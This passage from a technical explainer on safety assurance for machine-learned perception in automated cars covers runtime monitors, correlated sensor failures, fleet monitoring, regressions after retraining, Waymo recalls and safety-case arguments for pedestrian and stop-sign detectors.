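Correcting the scores is worth doing, but the error still more than doubled on corrupted data, and the adjustment for unfamiliar objects removed little of the increase. Corrected scores would mislead a planner most in bad weather. The measure also covers only objects the detector reported, so even a perfectly calibrated detector could miss people.

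### Predicting a missed object

Some researchers train a second network to predict when the first will miss something. Zimmermann and colleagues trained a monitor to compare a detector's internal activity with that of DINO, a general-purpose vision model, and to raise an alarm when the two did not match. At a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, the detector found 84.5 per cent of the people in the images that the monitor accepted, compared with 64.3 per cent in all images. In rain, snow and fog, the share rose only from 66.1 to 71.4 per cent. The higher figures leave out the people in the rejected images, whom a car would still have to avoid.

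*TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) reports a less encouraging result from testing a monitor for a lidar detector on nuScenes driving data. The monitor uses simple statistics of the detector's internal activity, such as the mean and maximum of each channel, over four successive frames. A frame counted as a failure if the detector missed at least one road user in a corridor 50 metres long and 11 metres wide in front of the car. The detector failed in 918 of 6,019 test frames, or 15 per cent.

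| Failures flagged | Good frames flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 24% | 27% |
| 80% | 50% | 22% |
| 90% | 64% | 20% |
| 95% | 76% | 18% |

The last column can be calculated from the other two and the number of failures. In the bottom row, an alarm raises the probability of a miss only from 15 to 18 per cent, which gives the planner almost no information. The detector's own confidence did worse than chance, with an AUROC of 44 per cent. Yatbaz and colleagues suggest this is because frames with misses tend to contain more objects, which raises the highest score in the frame. They recommend their monitor as an additional signal that takes little computation, and do not present it as a safety mechanism in its own right.

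### What a 1 per cent false-alarm rate means

A monitor that checks 10 images a second examines 36,000 an hour. If it wrongly flags 1 per cent of them, it raises 360 false alarms an hour, or one every ten seconds. To raise only one false alarm an hour, it could wrongly flag only 1 image in 36,000.

At its permitted miss rate, the network in the running example would miss one encounter every 1,000 hours, while the monitor would raise 360,000 false alarms in the same time. A car that braked hard for each false alarm would be more dangerous than one without a monitor.

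The system could wait for three alarms in a row before reacting, which would take a further 0.2 seconds, or 2.8 metres at 50 km/h. This would remove fewer false alarms than it would if they were independent, because successive images are no more independent here than in testing. Independent false alarms would occur three in a row about once every 28 hours. If instead each false alarm has an 80 per cent chance of continuing into the next image, the 360 alarms arrive in about 72 bursts an hour, and 46 of those bursts last for at least three images. Developers therefore need to measure false alarms per hour of continuous driving, rather than per image on separate photographs.

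### Redundant channels that fail together

Another approach is to compare the outputs of several detectors. *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception* (2024) describes a monitor that computes a safety-critical region around the car and checks whether the camera and lidar networks detect the same objects inside it. If only the lidar network detects an object there, the monitor raises an alarm. A disagreement does not show which network is right, and the monitor raises no alarm if both networks miss the same person.

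How much protection a second channel gives depends on how often the two fail together. If each fails with probability p and the correlation between their failures is ρ, the chance that both fail is

p² + ρ × p × (1 − p).

If each channel fails in 1 of 1,000 cases (p = 0.001) and the failures are independent, both channels fail together in one case in a million. A correlation of just 0.01 between the failures raises that to 11 in a million. At a correlation of 0.6 it is about 600 in a million, so the second channel removes only two fifths of the first channel's failures. This is why the shared fraction q had such a large effect on the target in Define.

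Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, measured the correlation between errors in pairs of small networks that classify handwritten letters or tiny photographs. With the same training data, the correlation was 0.71 to 0.74. Separate training data lowered it to between 0.57 and 0.66, while a different architecture or different initial parameters made hardly any difference. Training the networks to fail on different images could reduce the average correlation to zero, but it made each network less accurate. These networks were simple and made many errors, so the numbers may not carry over to a good pedestrian detector. Even so, they undermine any argument that two networks fail independently because different teams built them.

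Driving simulations show the same pattern. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) counted the misses and false detections common to all versions of a detector in CARLA. It tested up to five detector designs on one camera, and one design on up to five cameras placed within 60 centimetres of the centre.

| Number of versions | Errors shared by all, different designs | Errors shared by all, different camera positions |
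|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.4% | 19.4% |
| 2 | 9.6% | 15.5% |
| 3 | 6.8% | 13.3% |
| 4 | 5.0% | 11.4% |
| 5 | 4.4% | 9.7% |

If five detectors each got a fifth of the objects wrong independently, all five would be wrong on about 0.03 per cent of objects. The measured figure is more than a hundred times higher, although some of these shared errors may involve objects that no camera could make out, because the simulator labels everything in the scene. Pairs of similar designs shared more errors than dissimilar pairs. The figure was about 15 per cent for two members of the YOLO family and 7 per cent for the best mixed pair.

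The car also has to combine the versions' detections into one list of objects. Accepting every object that any version detects reduces misses but adds phantom objects, while requiring all versions to agree does the reverse. With four designs, Nagao and Machida got a mean average precision of 0.61 by accepting objects that at least two detected, 0.59 by accepting every detection and 0.49 by requiring all four to agree. The best single detector also scored 0.59.

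Using different kinds of sensor is the strongest reply to this objection, because darkness affects a camera much more than a lidar. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* says that different sensing principles reduce common weaknesses but cannot entirely remove them. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists faults that defeat redundancy even when every sensor seems healthy, such as delayed data and calibration errors. For example, if a lidar is turned one degree from its assumed direction, a pedestrian 40 metres away appears 70 centimetres to one side.

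Proving that two channels are nearly independent takes about as much data as redundancy was meant to save. By the formula in Gottschalk and colleagues, supporting a limit of one joint failure in a million this way takes roughly 3.8 million paired tests at 95 per cent confidence. Testing the joint failure rate directly would take 3 million, provided no joint failures occurred.

### A simple checker with the power to stop the car

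In the doer/checker arrangement, a complex component (the doer) drives the car, and a simpler one (the checker) limits what the doer can make the car do. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes the underlying pattern, called Simplex, in which a high-performance controller runs until safety conditions are threatened and a verified baseline controller then takes over. As with the battery monitor, engineers can concentrate the strictest verification on the simple part. The companies warn that they have to specify the boundary between doer and checker precisely.

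*Runtime Safety Assurance of Autonomous Vehicles used for Last-mile Delivery* (2023) describes a checker built for a delivery vehicle. It works in three steps:

1. It calculates a safe zone around the vehicle from its dynamics, speed and steering angle.
2. It looks for lidar points from obstacles inside the zone.
3. If it finds any, it can put the vehicle into a fail-safe mode, and only a remote operator can choose what happens next, such as limited automated driving.

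The car in the running example travels at 50 km/h and needs 26 metres to stop, so the zone would have to reach at least that far ahead. The checker would not need to classify objects, so it would stop the car even for a pedestrian whom the network had labelled a statue, or for a type of vehicle that nobody had defined.

It would do less for the scooter rider six metres from the lane, who is outside the zone until the last second. To protect every such rider, the zone would have to extend 18 metres to each side, the distance a rider covers while the car stops. A car with a zone that wide could hardly drive through a city. The checker can shrink the zone only by predicting who will move into it, which requires much of the perception it was supposed to do without.

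A common objection is that even the simple checker relies on perception, since its code has to separate obstacles from rain, spray and the road surface. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) accepts that complex perception makes a monitor hard to verify, and proposes one that does no perception. The main system has to provide evidence that its planned action is safe. The monitor only checks this evidence, which is often much easier than finding it. For instance, to drive on, the main system might have to supply lidar points that cover the lane ahead and lie flat on the road. If a pedestrian blocks the view of the road, the system cannot supply those points, even if its network has missed the pedestrian.

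This is a good reply for the space directly ahead, but it still requires trusting the sensor, and proving that a lane is empty now does not prove that it will stay empty. The design also makes the car stop when evidence is missing, so wet roads that return few lidar points could cause many unnecessary stops.

Monitors that are themselves trained networks face a harder objection, because they need the same assurance as the network they watch. Zimmermann and colleagues designed theirs so that an image unfamiliar to either the detector or the vision model should produce a mismatch and hence an alarm, but its much smaller benefit in bad weather shows that this does not always happen. A monitor can be far less reliable than the detector and still reduce risk, since an accident requires both to fail, but the benefit is then modest. A monitor that catches half of the misses halves the remaining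 risk if the car can respond in time. When set to catch that many, the monitor in *TRIM* also flagged 24 per cent of good frames. Under ISO/PAS 8800, a learned monitor also needs its own requirements, data and tests.

### What the car does after an alarm

Yang and Wang distinguish three responses. In a fail-degraded response, the car keeps driving, but at a lower speed and with a longer following distance. In a fail-operational response, it switches to a backup, such as a second network or a simpler controller without AI. In a fail-safe response, it performs a minimal risk manoeuvre, such as a controlled stop.

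Slowing down is the natural response to a weak signal such as an unfamiliar image, and Sämann and colleagues give the same example. With the reaction time and braking assumed earlier, slowing from 50 to 30 km/h shortens the stopping distance from 26 to 11 metres, and a false alarm does little more than delay the car. Emergency braking makes sense only after a strong signal, such as a solid object in the safe zone. A car stopped in a motorway lane is itself a hazard, so the safest response also depends on where the car is.

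At level 3 the car can also ask a person to take over, but this is too slow when the network misses a pedestrian. A driver who needs four seconds to look up and take the wheel travels 56 metres in that time at 50 km/h, more than twice the stopping distance. Takeover requests suit problems that develop more slowly, such as thickening fog.

### What the developers have to document

The white paper asks for three artifacts from the architecture half of Specify and one on observers from Develop and Evaluate.

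| Artifact | What it could contain for a pedestrian detector |
|---|---|
| Architecture specification | The network's layers, and the place of each observer and checker around it |
| Code and objective of uncertainty and observers | The program for each check, the weakness it addresses and its alarm threshold |
| Report on additional mechanisms | Redundant channels, measured shared failures, and the car's response to each alarm |
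| Code and evaluation report for observers | Failures caught and false alarms per hour, by weather, light and distance |

The evaluation report applies to one version of the network. Henriksson found that out-of-distribution detectors performed differently depending on the stage of training at which he applied them. A monitor that uses the network's internal activity therefore needs new tests after every retraining. A rule that uses only boxes and scores is easier to keep after retraining, but a limit such as FAME's 0.8 can become wrong when compression shifts the scores. The developers should also decide at this stage which alarms the car will record, because those recordings will be used, with other data, to monitor the fleet after release.

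## What happens to the safety evidence after release?

After release, the network's parameters stay fixed while new vehicles appear, cities rebuild junctions, and scooter riders arrive in a city that had none when the developers recorded the test set. The test report is still accurate about the encounters it covers, but those encounters no longer represent what the car meets on the road. On-board monitors react to single moments, so developers need data from the whole fleet to see that their evidence is going out of date. Collecting this data is the fleet part of Deploy and Monitor, the fourth step in the white paper.

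### What the fleet has to record

The companies ask for three artifacts but don't specify their contents. For a pedestrian detector, they could look like this:

| Artifact | Data it needs | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| KPI monitoring | Detections from every sensor, plus a random sample of recordings that people label | A miss rate above its limit |
| Corner-case monitoring | Sensor recordings from just before and after alarms, hard braking and calls for remote help | Situations missing from the dataset specification |
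| Distribution-shift monitoring | Counts of light, weather, places and object classes over weeks | A mix of encounters unlike the test data |

KPI monitoring is the hardest of these because data from the road is unlabeled. If 500 cars each drive 12 hours a day and have 20 pedestrian encounters an hour, the fleet has 120,000 encounters a day, and at the permitted rate the camera network misses 6 of them. A miss can be detected when the lidar reports a person whom the camera network did not. If the lidar also misses a fraction q = 0.1 of the people the camera network misses, it exposes 5.4 of the 6 misses on average. If a wet winter raises q to 0.5, it exposes only 3. The number of disagreements falls by almost half, which looks like an improvement, but the number of people whom both sensors miss rises from 0.6 a day to 3.

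Developers can avoid this problem by having people label a random sample. They need about 60,000 encounters without a miss to support the limit, according to the zero-miss formula. The fleet collects that many in half a day, but labelling them takes 1,000 hours at one minute each.

Corner-case monitoring takes fewer resources because the cars upload only selected events, but the selection can miss errors. For example, a scooter rider whom the detector labels "pedestrian" with high confidence may not set off an alarm, so developers also need triggers that don't depend on the network, such as hard braking or a complaint from the public.

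For distribution shift, the size of a change is a poor guide to its importance. If w_i is the share of encounters in condition i and p_i the network's miss rate there, a new mix of conditions changes the overall miss rate by

(w_1,new − w_1,old) × p_1 + … + (w_n,new − w_n,old) × p_n.

In the invented test results used earlier, the network missed 0.1 per cent of encounters on dry days, 0.4 per cent on rainy days and 4.5 per cent on rainy nights. If 5 per cent of all encounters move from dry days to rainy days, the overall miss rate rises by 0.015 percentage points. If they move to rainy nights instead, it rises by 0.22 points, about fifteen times as much. Like the earlier reweighting, this calculation fails when a new kind of road user appears.

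### What the developers can change

The companies list five responses to a problem in the field, only some of which involve retraining. In the scooter rider example, developers could add a safety mechanism, such as a rule that makes the planner use measured speeds. They could change the function so that the car drives more slowly near cycle paths. They could narrow the ODD to exclude a promenade where many people ride. They could add "scooter rider" as a class to the dataset attributes and retrain. Or they could change what the on-board monitors report, so that a "pedestrian" moving at 20 km/h raises an alarm.

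Narrowing the ODD is usually the quickest response because it needs no new network, and it gives engineers time to carry out the slower responses. Any of the five should trigger the manufacturer's change control process, in which engineers decide whether the fleet needs new software, a fresh validation of the existing software, or both. Validating unchanged software again makes sense when the streets have changed.

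### One update, from the street to the release

If the developers decide to retrain, the scooter update could go as follows:

1. A car brakes hard for a rider, and the braking triggers an upload of the sensor recordings. An engineer finds that the detector had labelled the rider "pedestrian".
2. The developers search the fleet's recordings for other riders, estimate how common they are, and keep the cars off the worst streets in the meantime.
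3. They add the class to the specifications, collect new drives, and correct old images in which labellers had called riders pedestrians. They set some of the new drives aside for testing.
4. They retrain the network, compress it and choose a new confidence threshold.
5. They run the old and new versions on the same test recordings and examine every encounter that only the old version detected.
6. They release the new version to a few cars first and compare their monitoring results with those of the remaining fleet.

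In the third step, it is difficult to decide how strongly to amplify rare cases in training, a problem the white paper acknowledges but does not resolve. With too few riders in the training data, the network may not learn the class, but with too many, its scores no longer match how often riders appear on the road.

Labelling can also slow the third step. In *AdaptAV* (2026), a network in the cloud, called the oracle, helps retrain the network in the car. A detector trained on Waymo's public dataset performed extremely poorly on BDD100K, a dataset not used in its training. Retraining on more of the new images gave higher accuracy but took longer, and sampling the camera too often risked overfitting. The experiment measured accuracy only for cars. The oracle was also trained only on the Waymo dataset, so it may share some of the weaknesses it is supposed to correct, and people would still need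 to check a sample of its output.

The last step takes ten days if 25 of the 500 cars get the new version, because together they have 6,000 encounters a day and need to reach 60,000.

### How a better average can hide new misses

Suppose the developers test both versions on 100,000 encounters, with these invented results:

| Encounters | Missed by the old network | Missed by the new network |
|---|---|---|
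| 1,000 scooter riders | 50 | 5 |
| 99,000 other people | 5 | 15 |
| All 100,000 | 55 | 20 |

Total misses fall by almost two thirds, but misses of people who are not on scooters triple, and the new network no longer meets the limit for that group.

*Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) defines a negative flip as a test example that the old network got right and the new one gets wrong. The negative flip rate is the fraction of test examples that are negative flips.

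Part of the explanation is chance, because training the same design twice produces different errors. Adding a class can make the problem worse. Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, explain this with the margin, which is the raw score of the correct class minus the highest raw score of any other class. If a person standing beside a scooter scores 4 for "pedestrian" and 3 for "cyclist", the margin is 1 and the label is right. If a new "scooter rider" class scores 4.2 for the same image, the margin falls to −0.2 and the label becomes wrong. In one of their experiments, adding the class "dog" interfered in this way with the existing class "cat".

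Both groups measured flip rates on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Ricci and colleagues trained the old network on half the categories and the new one on all of them. The errors below are for the half that both networks were trained on.

| Update | Error before | Error after | Negative flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same design, same data, trained again (Yan and colleagues) | 30.24% | 30.29% | 6.44% |
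| Categories doubled, same design (Ricci and colleagues) | 25.55% | 28.40% | 9.15% |
| Categories doubled, larger network (Ricci and colleagues) | 25.55% | 22.32% | 6.14% |

The last row is the most worrying because the lower overall error rate hides new errors. The rate fell by about 3 percentage points because 9.4 per cent of images went from wrong to right, while 6.1 per cent went from right to wrong. More than a quarter of the new network's errors were on images that the old one had classified correctly.

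Developers can reduce these regressions. Yan and colleagues trained the new network to imitate the old one, giving extra weight to examples the old one got right. For the same-data update, this cut negative flips from 6.44 to 2.35 per cent and left the error rate almost unchanged. Averaging several networks, both before and after the update, cut them to 1.70 per cent but required 187 million parameters instead of 12 million for one network, which is a lot for a car's computer. Ricci and colleagues protected the margins of the old classes, which lowered the rate in the last row from 6.14 to 3.49 per cent and slightly reduced the overall error. No method in either study eliminated negative flips.

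The percentages do not apply directly to a pedestrian detector, because these networks choose one label per photograph and their error rates are thousands of times higher than the target of 5 in 100,000. But flips occurred even when neither the design nor the data had changed, so it is not safe to assume that a detector would be free of them.

The usual regression test is too weak to catch them. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) calls for tests showing that a retrained algorithm performs at the same level as the old version. If that means average performance, the retrained network in the first row almost passes, even though it gets 6.44 per cent of the test images wrong that the old version got right. Forbidding every flip would be too strict, because it would block nearly every release, including those that prevent more harm than they cause. A more workable rule is to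 set a separate limit on flips for each class and condition and have engineers examine each new miss, since missing a person 80 metres away on the pavement matters less than missing one in the car's lane.

### Which evidence survives a retraining

*The missing link* (2021) proposes a safety-case structure in which the choice of claims depends on the perception task, not on the network that performs it. After retraining, developers recheck the numerical bounds that depend directly on the network, and software can recompute the higher-level bounds from these. The test datasets remain usable because they don't depend on the network either.

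That works when the task stays the same. The scooter update changes the task, so more of the evidence needs work:

| Evidence | After the scooter update |
|---|---|
| Dataset, labelling, requirements and KPI specifications | Revise for the new class |
| Sensor recordings | Reuse |
| Labels | Reuse, except where labellers called riders pedestrians |
| Sealed test set | Reuse if developers haven't learned which cases failed; correct the riders' labels and add new drives |
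| Scripting tools | Reuse after checking that they handle the new class |
| Hyperparameters, training baseline, compression record | Create again |
| Test reports | Create again for every class and condition |
| Evaluation of observers | Repeat, and refit any monitor that uses the network's internal activity |
| Failures shared with the second sensor | Measure again |
| Baselines for fleet monitoring | Start again for the new version |

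Developers could easily overlook the shared failures. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) reports 784 test items that a network classified correctly before further training and incorrectly afterwards, and warns that such faults may weaken defence in depth. A camera network can keep the same miss rate after retraining and still make the car less safe if its new misses occur in heavy rain, when the lidar also performs poorly. The old value of q and the target that the developers derived from it then no longer apply.

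Somebody also has to find all the claims that a change affects. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) estimates that a vehicle's assurance case may contain more than 150 smaller cases. The framework's maintenance phase includes analysing the impact of a change, repeating tests and updating the case. *Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance* (Cheng, Doan and colleagues, 2022) proposes automating part of the search, using a camera-based emergency brake on a factory vehicle as its example. The method attaches tags to the argument and turns each item of evidence into a measured quantity or a logical formula, so that a query can highlight the items a change has made invalid. The query can find only the dependencies that somebody tagged, and it is easy to leave out a link such as the one between retraining and q.

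### What the standards and the UN regulation expect

Clause 9 of ISO/TS 5083 covers the operation of the vehicle. According to the public contents list, its topics include field monitoring and data collection, cybersecurity monitoring, change management, inspection and repair, and crash and incident management. ISO/PAS 8800 adds reapproving an AI system after it is modified and maintaining its datasets.

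Both documents are voluntary, but UN Regulation No. 156, on software updates, is binding in countries that apply it. It requires a manufacturer to run a software update management system that records which software each vehicle type uses. Before an update, the manufacturer must assess whether it affects any approved system or the safety of the vehicle, and must submit changes that affect the approval to the authority that granted it. The regulation sets no limit on negative flips, so a manufacturer still has to justify its own limit.

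In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles instead of using this approval system, and must report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Those reports are public and give a rare view of how a driverless operator corrects its software.

### An update that made cars pass school buses

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced the regression behind its school-bus recall to its software release of 20 August 2025, which changed how the car predicts other road users' intentions. The software already had features to keep the car from obstructing priority vehicles such as buses. With the new predictions, a car that had stopped for a school bus could treat itself as an obstruction and drive on while the bus still had its stop arm out.

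Field monitoring detected the first known event on 22 September, about a week after the release had reached most of the fleet. In October, Waymo's engineers found the cause while investigating a rise in the rate of such events. NHTSA opened its own investigation on 17 October in response to media reports, according to its *ODI Resume* (2025). Waymo installed a correction between 5 and 17 November and filed the recall, covering 3,067 vehicles, on 10 December. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

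The fault came from combining new predictions with an existing rule. The filing does not describe any failure to recognise the bus, and it does not specify whether the prediction method was a trained network or whether Waymo had retrained it. A test of the predictions alone could have shown an improvement and missed the fault, so regression tests have to include the planner as well as the component that changed.

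Incidents continued after the correction, but not all for the same reason. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one in Austin on 12 January 2026. A Waymo car stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant a query about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. A monitoring report that counts only passed buses would group this event with those from the August release, so the count alone cannot show whether the correction worked, which NHTSA is now examining. Waymo has received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

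### Flooded roads and closed lanes

In the flooding case, Waymo narrowed the ODD first. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down, and drove into it. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo restricted its service the same day, using weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from fast roads at risk of flooding. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles and software dating back to March 2022, so a recent update did not introduce the weakness. Waymo left the form's field for the cause blank. The car had detected the water, so the cause was not a simple missed detection, though a network may have misjudged the depth. When NHTSA acknowledged the recall, Waymo was still developing the final remedy.

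A third recall, for motorway construction zones, does include a possible failure of recognition. Six Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs in Phoenix in April 2026, and the company restricted motorway driving until it had put mitigations in place. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says the software may have put too much weight on avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. Waymo does not say which cause applied to which event, or mention a network. The remedy depends on the cause, because more labelled pictures of cones could help with recognition but would not correct the planner's priorities.

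Waymo restricted motorway driving again, began updating the software on 16 June, and started returning to motorways on 25 June. In November, California barred its cars from motorways over a series of construction-zone incidents, and Waymo stopped driving on them nationwide. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo then filed another recall over closed lanes, for which the remedy was still in development. A second recall filed the same day followed a collision in which a car had obeyed a police officer's directions until something briefly hid the officer from view.

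## How do the artifacts become a safety case?

The four steps produce 22 kinds of safety artifact, and none of them alone can show that a pedestrian detector is safe enough. For example, a test report with no misses in 60,000 encounters supports release only if a limit of 5 misses in 100,000 is low enough, the labels are right, and the test encounters resemble those on the road. The companies' white paper makes the artifacts central to the safety argument but leaves the argument itself to each manufacturer.

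### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "the detector misses at most 5 in 100,000 pedestrian encounters at night". The evidence is an artifact, in this case the test report. The argument consists of the reasons the evidence makes the claim believable and the assumptions that also have to be true.

Many engineers draw this structure as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). Claims appear as goals, steps of reasoning as strategies, and evidence as solutions. Part of the diagram for the invented detector could contain these boxes:

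- **Goal:** The detector misses at most 5 in 100,000 encounters in each condition of the ODD.
- **Context:** The ODD is a city at up to 50 km/h, by day and night, dry or in rain.
- **Assumption:** The vehicle's engineers derived the limit correctly.
- **Strategy:** Argue separately for day, night and rain.
- **Goal for night:** The detector misses at most 5 in 100,000 encounters at night.
- **Solution for night:** The test report, with no misses in 60,000 encounters.

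With such a diagram, an assessor who doubts the night recordings can see at once which claims depend on them. A diamond under a box marks a part that the developers have not yet worked out. But using the notation does not ensure that the reasoning is sound. According to *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, GSN offers little guidance on whether the evidence is good enough, and engineers sometimes draw the diagram to document decisions they have already made.

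*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) provides ready-made GSN arguments for trained networks. The method comes from the University of York and, like the white paper, deals mainly with supervised, offline training. Its six stages cover the scope of the safety case, the requirements, the data, the training, the verification of the trained network, and its integration into the vehicle's system. At the end of each stage, developers fill in a standard argument with their own artifacts.

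The top goal in AMLAS is that the component satisfies the safety requirements that the vehicle's engineers gave it. AMLAS assumes that those requirements are correct, and the safety case for the whole vehicle has to justify that assumption. For example, if the engineers underestimated how often the camera and lidar miss the same person, the car could be too dangerous even if every claim about the network were true.

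Test results then support the claim that the network meets its requirements. Separate arguments about the data and the training explain why anyone should trust those results. The white paper's artifacts fit into an argument of this kind as follows:

| Step | Artifacts | Claim they support | Doubt that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Define | Requirements and KPI specifications | A detector within these limits is safe enough for this car | The limits depend on the planner and on failures shared with other sensors |
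| Define, Specify | Dataset specification, labelled dataset, dataset KPI report | The data represent the ODD | Nobody listed every relevant attribute |
| Define, Specify | Labelling specification, labelling quality report | The labels are accurate enough to count misses | Labellers and network may overlook the same people |
| Specify | Architecture specification, report on additional mechanisms | Another part of the car catches the network's misses | Darkness or rain may defeat both |
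| Develop and Evaluate | Hyperparameters, training baseline | The developers controlled the training | A well-controlled process can still produce a poor network |
| Develop and Evaluate | Test reports, compression record | The network in the car meets its limits | The developers may have used the test set too often |
| Specify, Develop and Evaluate | Observer code and evaluation report | Observers notice dangerous outputs | A confident miss may set off no alarm |
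| Deploy and Monitor | KPI, corner-case and shift monitoring | The evidence still applies | The fleet may not record what every sensor misses |

### A stop-sign detector under ISO/PAS 8800

Hawkins led the writing of AMLAS and also wrote BSI's guide to applying ISO/PAS 8800. The guide traces a stop-sign detector example from the vehicle's hazards to a test result, so a reader can check how each claim follows from the one before.

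The vehicle's engineers first decide how many missed stop signs per 1,000 miles they can accept. They then consider how many signs the car will pass, how many images it gets of each one, and how far away it must start braking. This leads to three safety requirements for the detector:

- **SR1:** It correctly detects stop signs on the car's planned path in 95 per cent of the images in which one is within 80 metres.
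- **SR2:** It does not report stop signs that are not there. The requirement includes a figure of 99 per cent per image.
- **SR3:** It places each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

Hawkins does not publish the accepted number of misses per 1,000 miles or the calculation that leads from it to 95 per cent. That calculation matters because SR1 pools all images, as Pai's target for no-entry signs did. A network could therefore satisfy SR1 and still miss every image of one sign in twenty.

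SR2 is also ambiguous. It requires that the component "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame". This could mean that at least 99 per cent of images without a stop sign must produce no detection. At 10 images a second, that would still allow a false detection every ten seconds. It could also mean that the confidence score of a false detection must not exceed 99 per cent, in which case a phantom sign with a score of 0.98 in every image would be acceptable.

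The developers turn the three safety requirements into two testable requirements for the network. MLR1 requires a mean average precision of at least 0.90 in detecting a stop sign. MLR2 extends this requirement to four levels each of rain and fog, four glare settings, and three settings each for ambient light, damage to the sign and how much of it is hidden.

They also write five data requirements and check them against about 52,000 images from German roads, which show 43 classes of traffic sign. They set aside 20 per cent of the images in each class for internal testing.

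| | Data requirement | How the developers respond |
|---|---|---|
| DR1 | Images represent those from the car's camera | They accept another camera with comparable performance and the same resolution |
| DR2 | All signs in the images are found on UK roads | They remove images of signs that do not apply in the UK |
| DR3 | Each box encloses the whole sign, even if part of it is hidden | They train the labellers and check a random sample |
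| DR4 | There are equal numbers of every sign in the UK regulations | They merge rare wildlife warnings into one class and use fewer speed-limit images |
| DR5 | Samples represent every viable combination of the MLR2 conditions | They add synthetic images where real ones are scarce |

Training starts from a network taken from an autonomous truck's perception system. The developers train many candidates and keep those that meet MLR1 and MLR2 on the internal test data. From these they choose a Pareto-optimal one, meaning no other candidate has fewer misses without more false detections, or fewer false detections without more misses. Several networks can be Pareto-optimal, so the developers have to judge how much worse a missed sign is than a false detection. They record their reasons in a development log.

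People not involved in development then create a separate verification dataset. The chosen network keeps the required precision on this dataset up to a haze setting of 0.5.

### Does a mean average precision of 0.90 imply SR1?

A network can meet MLR1 without meeting SR1. Suppose it detects 90 of 100 stop signs, reports no false ones, and misses the other ten at every confidence threshold. Its precision is 1 up to a recall of 0.90 and counts as 0 beyond that, so the area under the precision-recall curve is exactly 0.90. This meets MLR1, but SR1 requires the network to detect 95 per cent of the signs.

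Raising the limit to 0.95 would rule out this network, but meeting MLR1 would still not be equivalent to meeting SR1. Because average precision covers many confidence thresholds, a network with a high score might find 97 per cent of signs at a low threshold but only 90 per cent at the higher threshold that the developers choose to avoid phantom detections. If many test images show signs more than 80 metres away, a network could also fail MLR1 because of those signs and still satisfy SR1.

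The link to SR3 is no stronger. Hawkins notes that developers have to justify the choice of 0.90, and suggests showing that a box with too little overlap with the true one to meet MLR1 also breaks the 1.2-metre limit. But the argument needs to show that every box that meets MLR1 also places the sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. Suppose the car estimates a sign's distance from its size in the image, and the box for a sign 80 metres away is 5 per cent too small in width and height. The overlap is 0.95², or about 0.90, which most benchmarks would count as excellent. The estimated distance is 80/0.95, or 84.2 metres, so the error is more than three times the limit.

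Hawkins acknowledges that combining several measures in one score requires understanding how the score reflects each of them. In AMLAS, Hawkins and colleagues had already warned that relying too much on a single measure can produce systems that meet their acceptance criteria but still behave in unintended ways. Henriksson identifies the difficulty of expressing a network's performance in safety-related measures as a major obstacle to using deep learning in safety-critical systems. For the stop-sign detector, developers can address these problems by measuring detections within 80 metres, false detections and position errors separately, all at the threshold the car will use.

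### What the German images can support

German and British stop signs are both red octagons with the word STOP, so German images are reasonable evidence of what a British stop sign looks like. They are weaker evidence of its surroundings, because traffic in Britain keeps left and signs usually stand on the other side of the image. Mirroring the German images would correct the side but reverse the lettering.

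The larger problem is false detections. A detector for British roads has to tell stop signs from other British signs, adverts and shop fronts, many of which do not exist in Germany. DR2 excludes foreign signs from the data but does not add British ones. DR4 requires every sign in the UK regulations, but merging or thinning German images cannot supply signs that exist only in Britain. Merging the wildlife warnings may be sensible, but it departs from DR4 as written, so the developers should change the requirement and explain why. A verification set recorded on British roads would remove much of the doubt, but Hawkins describes only German recordings extended with synthetic images.

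The dataset has too few images to meet DR5 in full. The six conditions in MLR2 allow 1,728 combinations per class, or 74,304 across 43 classes, which is more than the number of images. Some combinations are not viable. Ruling out glare in the dark and in the thickest fog, for example, leaves 1,080 per class. Balanced classes would have about 1,200 images each, but only about 970 after the developers set aside the internal test data. Some combinations would therefore have no training image even if the images were spread evenly, and real recordings cluster in ordinary weather.

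One image per combination would also provide almost no evidence of performance. The zero-miss formula used in testing requires 59 independent images without a miss to support a detection rate of 95 per cent in one combination. For 1,080 combinations, that is about 64,000 images of stop signs alone. The developers could group combinations they expect to be equally difficult, but they would then have to justify the grouping. They can also generate the missing images, but the doubt is then about whether the images are realistic instead of whether there are enough.

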